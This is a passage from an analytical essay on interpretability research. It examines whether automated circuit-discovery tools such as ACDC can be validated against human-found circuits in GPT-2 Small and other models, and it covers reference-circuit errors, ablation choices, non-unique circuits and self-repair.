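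Some of the same people also worked on both ACDC and the earlier analyses. Arthur Conmy, an author of the IOI analysis, and Stefan Heimersheim, an author of the Docstring one, are both authors of ACDC. Alexandre Variengien, who worked on IOI and Greater-Than, and Jett Janiak, the other author of the Docstring analysis, gave feedback on a draft of the ACDC paper. This overlap has advantages, since Heimersheim was well placed to help turn the Docstring analysis into an answer key. But it also means people with the same training and assumptions decided what counts as a component, which experiments to trust, and which doubtful parts belong in the key, and an outsider might have decided differently.

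Later developers reused the same circuits. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested edge attribution patching on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring with the task metrics from the ACDC study. Hsu and colleagues used the same three circuits and tuned some parts of CD-T by hand, such as the number of heads to select in each round. When they traced the IOI circuit step by step to illustrate CD-T, they departed from their algorithm and partly followed Wang and colleagues' analysis to decide which token positions to examine. The trace agreed with most of the published circuit, but a user studying a new behaviour would have no earlier analysis to follow.

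Tools can overfit to known circuits even if nobody tunes them deliberately. If researchers keep testing ideas on the same three circuits and drop the ideas that do badly, the surviving tools will suit those circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* identifies this overfitting as a risk for tools built on language models, which may also have memorized the published answer.

A reference circuit can itself come from an automated tool. Conmy and colleagues describe how another team used ACDC to find how GPT-2 Small predicts gendered pronouns, then checked the result by examining attention patterns and doing further patching. If a later tool finds the same circuit, the match is evidence of agreement with ACDC at least as much as with people.

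### When agreement is the right test

Much of this criticism matters less if the claim made for a tool is modest. Conmy and colleagues mainly claim that ACDC automates one step of what researchers already do. The shared method is not a flaw for that claim, and the obvious test is to compare ACDC's output with what researchers found. The run that returned nine correct IOI heads took eight minutes on one GPU. Someone who would otherwise do the patching by hand mostly wants to know whether the program gets the same result, and here it largely did.

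Atkinson and Prakash (2024) take a similar view in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes. Atkinson considers ACDC's results relatively poor, and thinks the ACDC paper is well known mostly for the idea that a program can discover circuits and be evaluated against known ones. He thinks this idea has held up reasonably well. Comparison with known circuits also catches mistakes such as a bug in the code or a badly chosen threshold, which will often cause a failure on IOI. It's much better to find these mistakes there than on a behaviour that nobody understands.

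Even the modest claim goes a little beyond the evidence. Researchers repeat the patching with different prompts or different divisions of the model until they are satisfied with the explanation, while ACDC makes a single pass with the settings its user supplies. A tool that does what researchers do, only faster, will also make their errors faster. Using the same score to argue that a tool's circuits are correct where no person has looked is a larger problem, because that argument needs all three premises.

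### Calibration with a known signal

Experimental scientists have argued for decades about a similar problem, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises it as a circle in which scientists consider an instrument good because it gives good results, and consider the results good because they come from a good instrument. Collins held that calibration alone can't break the circle, but that an agreement among scientists that comes from outside the experiment does.

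Validation can become circular if researchers trust ACDC because it finds the IOI circuit, then treat the same match as a reason to trust the circuit. Each inference has some value, but one match can't fully support both the tool and the circuit.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration is a reasonable strategy that lets physicists validate results independently of how they interpret them. To calibrate an apparatus, they check that it reproduces a known phenomenon, often using a surrogate signal in place of the one they are looking for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin argues that the search for gravity waves, one of the cases in this debate, is not at all typical of physics experiments. His point depends on whether the surrogate signal is an adequate substitute.

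Franklin's reply is convincing for physics but gives weaker support to circuit tools. A physicist who feeds a pulse into a detector knows the size of the pulse because she made it. Nobody put the IOI circuit into GPT-2 Small; people inferred it from patching experiments. Testing ACDC against that circuit is therefore more like comparing it with an older method than checking it against a known answer. Models with a planted mechanism come closer to the physicist's test, although they raise Franklin's question about whether they are adequate stand-ins for ordinary models.

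### Agreement between different tools

If one tool's match with people is weak evidence, a match between several tools may be stronger. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued this way about microscopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he held that it would be a preposterous coincidence for two totally different kinds of physical system to produce the same pattern of dots if the pattern were not real. Different instruments have different systematic errors, so they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust when several independent methods lead to it, and warned that a result can seem robust without being so when the methods are not really independent.

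Variety doesn't always help. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, modelled evidence from instruments that may not work, and a preprint by Hartmann and Bovens (2001) reports that a hypothesis sometimes gets more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. For example, suppose that a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, that any instrument has only a 10% chance of working, and that a broken one gives a positive result at random 30% of the time. Two positive results from separate instruments raise confidence to 65%. Two from the same instrument raise it to 69%, because a broken instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition suggests that this one works.

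That reasoning depends on broken instruments behaving randomly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, looked at instruments with a systematic bias and found that variety regains its value, though with complications when the sources are only partly independent. In the example, suppose that 30% of broken instruments always give a positive result and the rest always give a negative one. A second positive result from the same instrument then leaves confidence at 58%, while one from a separate instrument raises it to 65%.

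Circuit tools are closer to the biased instruments. ACDC returns the same circuit every time it runs with the same prompts and settings, so repeating the run adds no evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information in either of these models, while HISP clearly gives some, even if its circuits are wrong. So agreement between different tools should count for more than repeated runs of one tool, and how much more depends on whether the tools share a bias.

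The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that attribution patching, the basis of edge attribution patching, uses gradients to approximate ordinary patching. The version of HISP that the ACDC team tested is the same calculation as attribution patching, apart from an absolute value. When these tools agree with ACDC, this mainly shows that the approximation is good enough.

The approximation isn't always very accurate. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues plotted the scores from edge attribution patching against the effects of actual patching and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The two methods may therefore make some different mistakes. The same scores still recovered the human circuits better than ACDC did on average over the three tasks, which shows that recovery is weak evidence of accuracy.

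CD-T is a better candidate for an independent check, because it doesn't approximate the effect of a patch. But it measures each head's deviation from an average over corrupted prompts, and Hsu and colleagues took the corrupted prompts for IOI and Docstring from the original studies. In a refinement step, their algorithm also ablates everything outside the circuit and drops a head if the circuit does better at the task without it. So if the prompts or the metric are misleading, CD-T and ACDC can both err in the same way.

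Tools can share a blind spot even when their methods differ more than this. In the tiny transformer where either of two heads was enough, ACDC found one head, HISP found neither, and Subnetwork Probing found one head along with several parts that don't matter. A researcher who kept only the heads that all three tools found would have kept none. Agreement between ACDC and CD-T should count for more than agreement between ACDC and edge attribution patching, but three tools that share prompts and a metric, and that all remove one part at a time, are far from independent.

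### A few circuits that people could understand

The remaining premise is that the known behaviours resemble the ones on which people will use the tools. There are not many known behaviours to go on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* collects six published analyses that explain what the components do and group them by function:

| Behaviour | Model | Parts in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
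| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads |
| Naming the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads |
| Tracking which item is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

Two of the six are the same task, and five are in models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Docstring, the other standard test, is in a four-layer model that its makers released to make interpretability research easier. It still picks the right name only 60 to 65% of the time in Hsu and colleagues' data, so they kept only the examples it got right.

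Researchers also chose these behaviours because they expected to understand them. Conmy and colleagues explain that people usually pick a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. Hanna and colleagues used only tasks simple enough for GPT-2 Small, which ruled out several published ones. These choices are sensible for research, but they make the known circuits a poor sample of what goes on inside a language model.

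The reference circuits probably also come mainly from behaviours on which patching works well, because researchers often have no circuit to publish when patching gives a confusing answer. Most of the tools rely on patching or approximate it, so they may do better on these behaviours than on others. Suppose a tool finds the mechanism for 90% of the behaviours on which patching works well and 30% of the rest. Its record on known circuits will suggest a success rate of 90%. If four-fifths of the behaviours people care about are of the second kind, the real rate is 42%, and more tests on the first kind wouldn't reveal this. Syed and colleagues acknowledge the basic difficulty that nobody can measure recovery on a task people don't yet understand.

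A tool that has done well on some tasks can still fail on another simple task in the same model. After edge attribution patching had done well on the three standard circuits, Hanna and colleagues tried it on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". They measured faithfulness, so they didn't need a human circuit for comparison. The tool's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left once the team removed the parts with no connection to the input or output. One cause was a single missing edge, from the token input to the first MLP layer, which the other methods all ranked highly. The team saw no such total failure in two larger models, though they didn't test very small circuits there.

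## Errors and gaps in the human analyses

Judging a tool reliable because it recovers the reference circuit also assumes that the circuit is close to the true mechanism. A direct check is to test the reference circuit as if it were a tool's output, by ablating everything in the model except the circuit's edges and seeing whether the model still does the task.

### The answer keys run as circuits

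Conmy and colleagues ran this check on their own three keys, with resampling ablation:

| Answer key | Metric | Full model | Key alone | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 1041 edges | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than, 262 edges | Probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring, 37 edges | Logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The human-found circuit for IOI keeps 79% of the model's logit difference, and the one for Greater-Than keeps 86% of its probability difference. Both are incomplete, but they do well for circuits with about 3% of the model's edges or fewer. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so its exponential gives a typical ratio between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's. By this measure, the circuit alone gives the tokens that the full model expects probabilities that are too low by a factor of about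 1.1 on Greater-Than, 1.6 on IOI and 3 on Docstring.

The Docstring key fails at the task. Heimersheim and Janiak's test of eight heads with all the connections between them (464 edges) did better, but the logit difference was still negative, at −0.62. ACDC has its highest AUC, 0.982, on this key. One ACDC run returned a 34-edge circuit very similar to the key, with a logit difference of −1.7. A larger circuit of 258 edges matched the key less closely but had a logit difference of 0.58. A near-perfect recovery score on Docstring therefore shows that ACDC can reproduce a circuit that gets the answer wrong.

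Heimersheim and Janiak had added heads 0.2 and 0.4 by hand, but Conmy and colleagues left them out of the reference circuit as irrelevant. That decision seems right, but it also gave ACDC two fewer misses, because its 34-edge circuit lacked both heads. ACDC did find head 1.0, which was not among the original eight and which Heimersheim and Janiak later added because it improved performance. Conmy and colleagues expect that reference circuits in general also include irrelevant components and omit relevant ones, and warn that their "ground truth" is not fully reliable.

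### Six choices behind one score

The score of 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit depends on how they ran the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

| Choice | Some of the options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP layers, single neurons | Heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, edges, full paths from input to output | Whole components |
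| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, the value on another prompt | An average |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Which parts | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller et al. (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then retested the IOI circuit, varying what they ablated, the replacement values and the token positions. They scored the circuit by how much of the full model's performance it recovered. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Using values from single three-name prompts instead of averages lowered them, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

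The published circuit specifies particular edges at particular token positions, so the fairest test keeps only those edges at those positions and ablates all the others. In that test the median score was well over 100%. This suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit, which are missing from the human account, normally reduce the logit difference.

The score also depended on smaller details. It was higher when the sentence named the giver first ("Mary and John went to the store"), and it rose with the number of three-name prompts in the average. It also changed depending on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, which here gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either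 prompt. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%.

The real circuit behaves similarly. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

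They found similar problems in two other circuits. The Docstring circuit did much better when they replaced the values on ablated edges with averages than with values from another prompt, a method called resampling ablation. Under resampling ablation, the circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball in the larger model Pythia-2.8B never gave the right sport. Its discoverers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the failure doesn't refute them, but it means their circuit can't be used as a complete answer key.

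These results are a problem for recovery scores because tools and people often ablate in different ways. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, while ACDC replaces the activations along individual edges with those from other prompts. Even if each finds the right circuit for its own kind of ablation, the score would count every difference between the two circuits as the tool's mistake.

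### The prompts on which the circuits fail

An average over prompts can hide rare but complete failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by measuring the KL divergence between circuit and model on a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts for each of the three tasks. In one version, each corrupted prompt matched the normal one in everything the original studies had held fixed, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence. In the other, any corrupted prompt from the task could be paired with any normal one.

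| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, mean | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| Matched pairs, 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| Matched pairs, worst | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
| Any pairs, mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Any pairs, worst | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

The matched pairs are the fairer test. With unmatched pairs, the ablation also replaces information about the place and object, which nobody claimed the circuit carries. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test with unmatched pairs by arguing that, in the human explanation, the place and object play no part in finding the name.

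Even with matched pairs, the IOI circuit sometimes fails badly on ordinary sentences. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house, and the missing word is the name of the person Jacob gave a necklace to. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with a logit 6.5 above the second-ranked token's, which makes "Jacob" almost 700 times as likely as any other token.

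Romantic objects seem to cause some of the mismatch. The dataset has only eight objects, yet eight of the ten worst matched examples involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The other two involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the unmatched pairs by object, kisses and necklaces did especially badly, though some other combinations of object and place did too. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Nobody has identified those parts, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with an account in which the object doesn't matter.

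On Docstring, seven of the ten worst unmatched examples used the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the normal prompt didn't contain it, so information from the corrupted prompt was leaking in through edges missing from the key.

The Greater-Than circuit did much better. In all ten of its worst unmatched examples, its top prediction was the same as the model's. The largest divergences came from sentences with a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, paired with corrupted sentences where almost any year is valid. Among the three reference circuits, the evidence for being close to the true mechanism is strongest for Greater-Than and weakest for Docstring.

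The prompts in these studies also cover only a narrow version of each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into variants and finds a separate circuit for each, using a method related to edge attribution patching. A circuit from one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. For IOI, all three models had pairs of variants in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. These circuits came from a tool, so they may contain errors. But "the IOI circuit" may be the circuit for only a few sentence templates, and a tool run on other templates could correctly return a different circuit.

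### Two accounts of the same small network

A human analysis can also list the right parts but misdescribe what they do. This has happened in networks far simpler than GPT-2 Small, where researchers can check every possible input.

The task comes from group theory. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. A network with one hidden layer receives two rearrangements and has to output the single equivalent one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and output the rearrangement that best fits the product.

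Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a different algorithm for the same task and kind of network. In their account, a typical neuron stays inactive if the result moves a certain object to a certain place. Otherwise, it fires and raises the scores of rearrangements that don't make that move.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real features of single neurons but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account treated the matrix multiplication step as a black box. The other account left the output weights largely unexplained and didn't mention the bias term. Wu and colleagues found that each matrix representation shuffles a small, fixed set of vectors, and that the network has a neuron for every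 pair of these vectors. This also explained why the first study had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The common one needs only 25 neurons because its set has 5 vectors, while the rare one has a set of 10 and needs 100 neurons.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a proof about the network's accuracy:

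1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the account describes.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on how far the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in a way that would hurt the right answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin in step 2 exceeds the difference in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

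A good account of a network should make it possible to prove that the network is highly accurate in less time than it takes to try every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested two accounts this way. The earlier account, from Stander and colleagues, gave no guarantee for any of the networks. The new account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of them, in roughly a third of the time needed to try every input, and gave no guarantee for the rest. In many of the failed cases, Wu and colleagues found specific ways in which the network departed from their description. They add that a failed proof is weak evidence against an account, because the bounds may be too loose.

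Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network and found no reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network in which that account can't be true, and the results still seemed to support it. Interventions can therefore seem to support a wrong account. The explanations of the IOI heads also rest largely on interventions, and nobody has an accuracy proof to check them against.

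### The clock and the pizza

Another revision concerns modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as with hours on a clock. Networks trained on it place each number a on a circle, at the angle θ_a = 2πfa/n, where n is the modulus and f is a frequency that the network learns. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that networks then combine a and b in one of two ways, depending on their attention:

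clock: ( cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b) )

pizza: ( cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b )

The clock algorithm adds the angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs, while the pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors, so the result can fall anywhere in a disc.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a trained network of each kind from Zhong's team and analyzed all the neurons with the same frequency together. Both networks had the disc, and the two pictures were nearly identical. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each. They found the same similarity between the two kinds in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract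 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

The two papers share several authors, so they count as one team's view. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of a computation should include, since the earlier of the two accepts that clocks and pizzas differ at a low level. But anyone grading explanations against the 2023 account would have marked a tool wrong for describing the "clock" network as adding vectors, and that description now looks like the better one.

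### Whether there is one circuit to find

All of this assumes that a correct circuit exists and that people may have missed it. But there may be several circuits that pass every test equally well. A small network with four hidden units, u1 to u4, shows how this can happen. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. The network outputs 1 when u1 + u2 + u3 − 2·u4 is above 0.5.

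| a, b | u1: a and not b | u2: b and not a | u3: a or b | u4: a and b | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Of the 15 ways to keep at least one unit and set the others to zero, six still give XOR on all four inputs: u1 with u2, u3 with u4, three sets of three units, and the full set. The two smallest circuits share no units and compute XOR in different ways. If people had published u1 and u2 as the reference circuit, a tool that returned u3 and u4 would have perfect faithfulness but zero recovery.

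Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran this kind of exhaustive search on networks that had learned such functions by training. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits were perfect. They then looked for every consistent way to read each perfect circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron whose activation is a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

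The team also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. Neurons matched a step if changing them had the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. Language models may therefore have fewer too, since they use the same components for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models. A bad circuit also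 has few chances to fail on a task with so few distinct inputs.

### Several circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that GPT-2 has more than one IOI circuit. The team trained a tool to find a circuit, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1158 and 1289 edges and shared only 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The team went on to find 20 good circuits, with less and less in common, and one that had only three edges. None of those three edges was essential, because the tool could still find good circuits without it.

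This striking result doesn't show that GPT-2 normally runs 20 mechanisms side by side. The tests set every other edge to zero and required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, which is much easier than matching the model's full output. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1193 of the second circuit's 1289 edges remained. The loss of the 96 edges the two circuits share might explain part of the drop. But the second circuit seems to work only when tens of thousands of other edges are also removed, so it may describe what a heavily cut-down GPT-2 can do more than what the intact model does. Conmy and colleagues had already found that, with zero ablation, a tool that learns which parts to keep can have some success even in a model with shuffled weights. Chen and colleagues can reply that they saw the same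 pattern with other major circuit-finding methods.

A stricter test gives a nearly opposite result. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to IOI. The researchers copied the heads' activations from one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads. They also tested five models with the same architecture and a shared training recipe that differed only in their random starting point. In each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. So a smallest circuit can be unique within a model, at least for one kind of intervention and one pass mark. With a pass mark of 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others three, although all were about 99% accurate. A reference circuit from one model is therefore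 a poor guide to another, even when they behave almost identically.

Uniqueness may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the group of neurons that a study would normally report for a question, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Some redundancy is probably real, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

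The results also depend on the size of a circuit's parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in five models, circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task. But ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. We may therefore learn little about a task from a stable circuit.

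### Choosing among circuits

One response is to prefer the simplest circuit. This works in the five models with a single sufficient pair, but the XOR network has two circuits of two units each, so neither is simpler. Méloux and colleagues had the same problem, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The simplest circuit may also leave out most of what people want to know. Three heads can carry the IOI answer in GPT-2 Small, but Wang and colleagues described seven classes of head, and most of those classes help determine which name to copy.

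Researchers could instead demand more interventions. In the XOR network, setting only u4 to zero makes the output wrong when both inputs are 1. The intact network therefore depends on u4, and an account that includes only u1 and u2 is incomplete, even though those two units can do the task alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest a standard of this kind, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. But more tests don't always identify the right units. Setting u1, u2 or u3 to zero one at a time changes nothing, so u4 looks like the only important unit, but it can't compute XOR alone. Researchers would have to ablate combinations of units, and in a language model there are soon too many combinations to test.

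The remaining option is to accept several descriptions. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Chen and colleagues similarly regard each circuit as one valid version among many.

Accepting this means giving up the single answer key, because a reliable tool may return a valid circuit that nobody has published. Suppose that reliable tools therefore match the key only 70% of the time instead of 90%, while unreliable ones still match 60% of the time. If we were initially 50% confident that a tool was reliable, a match would raise our confidence only to 54%. A failure would lower it to 43%, rather than to the 20% implied by the 90% match rate. Recovery tests would then lose most of their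 power to rule out bad tools, which was their main strength.

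## Components that only the tool finds

When a tool reports a component that is missing from the answer key, it counts as an error. If the key is incomplete, some of these errors may be discoveries. ACDC's two runs on IOI contain possible examples. The strict run (τ = 0.0575) found nine heads, all of them in the human circuit. The loose run (τ = 0.00398) found 443 edges, including some from heads that are missing from the human analysis, such as 9.2 and 11.11. It also found the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10.

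Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads "extraneous", but they judge this by comparison with the published circuit and describe no further experiments on those heads. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 appear only at a loose threshold, but that doesn't show they are extraneous, because the same is true of the negative name movers, which people had found by hand.

### Four readings of an extra component

An extra component could be at least four different things, and further tests could help to tell them apart:

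| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The tool made an error | On new prompts, ablating or restoring the component, alone or with others, has no more effect than doing so to a random component |
| People missed a real part | Adding it to the human circuit brings the output closer to the full model's, on new prompts and with several kinds of ablation |
| It matters only in some settings | The effect appears with one kind of ablation, prompt set or threshold and disappears with another |
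| It is redundant or works against the answer | Ablating it alone changes little or raises the logit difference, but it has a clear effect once another component is gone |

The evidence so far fits several of these for 9.2 and 11.11. An edge survived the loose run if removing it raised the KL divergence by as little as about 0.004, averaged over 50 sentences from one template, so a quirk of that template could be enough to keep it. But the IOI answer key has a divergence of 0.44 from the full model when run alone, so it probably lacks something. Miller and colleagues' tests also suggest that parts outside the human circuit normally lower the logit difference. A quick first test would be to add the two heads to the key and see whether the divergence on new sentences falls more than it does when two random heads are added instead.

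### Heads that lower the right answer

Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "John" when "John" is correct, which seems an odd behavior for training to produce. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied this head on ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. In their example, a text begins "All's fair in love and", and earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In IOI, the name movers also predict "John" by copying it from the text, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

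The team tested this account on the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the head responds most strongly to an earlier copy of the token that the model is about to predict. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from replacing its direct effect on the output by an average:

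share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression left) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified analysis of the head's attention doesn't fully match its behaviour on real text. But the result doesn't depend on IOI sentences, so it is good evidence that head 10.7 is a real part of the model with a general function.

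Tools miss such heads partly because of the metric. Optimising KL divergence instead of logit difference helps, but KL divergence rises only slightly when a negative head is removed from a model that is already confident. Suppose "John" and "Mary" are the only possible answers and the full model has a logit difference of 4. Removing a head that adds 2 lowers the difference to 2 and gives a KL divergence of 0.073. Removing a head that subtracts 2 raises the difference to 6 and gives a KL divergence of only 0.020. At a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC would keep the first head and delete the second, though their effects on the logit difference are equal and opposite. At τ = 0.00398, it would keep both. GPT-2 Small's output includes thousands of other tokens, but this asymmetry may help explain why the negative name movers appeared only in the run with the lower threshold.

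### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup name movers are hard to find for a different reason. They contribute little while the name movers are working. When the name movers copy a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. If a researcher ablates the name movers, both effects reverse, so the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less. Both changes push the logit difference back up, which researchers call *self-repair*.

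To measure how much of the repair each later head does, McDougall and colleagues recorded its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of head c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i),

with the sum running over all later heads. With invented numbers for the three groups:

| Heads | Before | After ablating the name movers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 6 | 0 | |
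| Negative heads | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Backup heads | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The name movers supplied 6, but removing them lowers the total by only 1, so the repair is 5. The negative heads account for 2 of that 5, or 40%. In GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads' actual share was 39%.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 stops suppressing a word, the word is still strongly predicted at 11.10, which then suppresses it more. The backup heads are less well understood. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "John" made little difference to most of them, so they must respond to some other information in that output.

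Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 Small and IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and might otherwise explain the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and measured self-repair for each attention head on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but only partly, so ablating one still had a small but noticeable effect.

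Self-repair distorts a search that removes one part at a time, whether the part is a head or an edge. If a tool ablates a whole name mover, later heads compensate, and the name mover looks less important than it is. If the tool ablates only the edge from the name mover to the logits, as ACDC does, the backup heads still receive the name mover's normal output and don't compensate. The test then captures the name mover's full importance but doesn't reveal the backups. When ACDC tests a backup head's own edge to the logits, it removes only the small contribution the head normally makes.

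### OR gates

The simplest case of redundancy is an OR gate, a component that responds if at least one of its inputs is active. Conmy and colleagues built one into the tiny transformer on which all three of their tools failed. With inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if either input is 1, so removing one of two active inputs changes nothing.

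Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare OR gates with two other kinds of connection. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and what they call an ADDER gate sums them. With two inputs, the output changes as follows:

| Gate | Both active, then ablate one | Neither active, then restore one |
|---|---|---|
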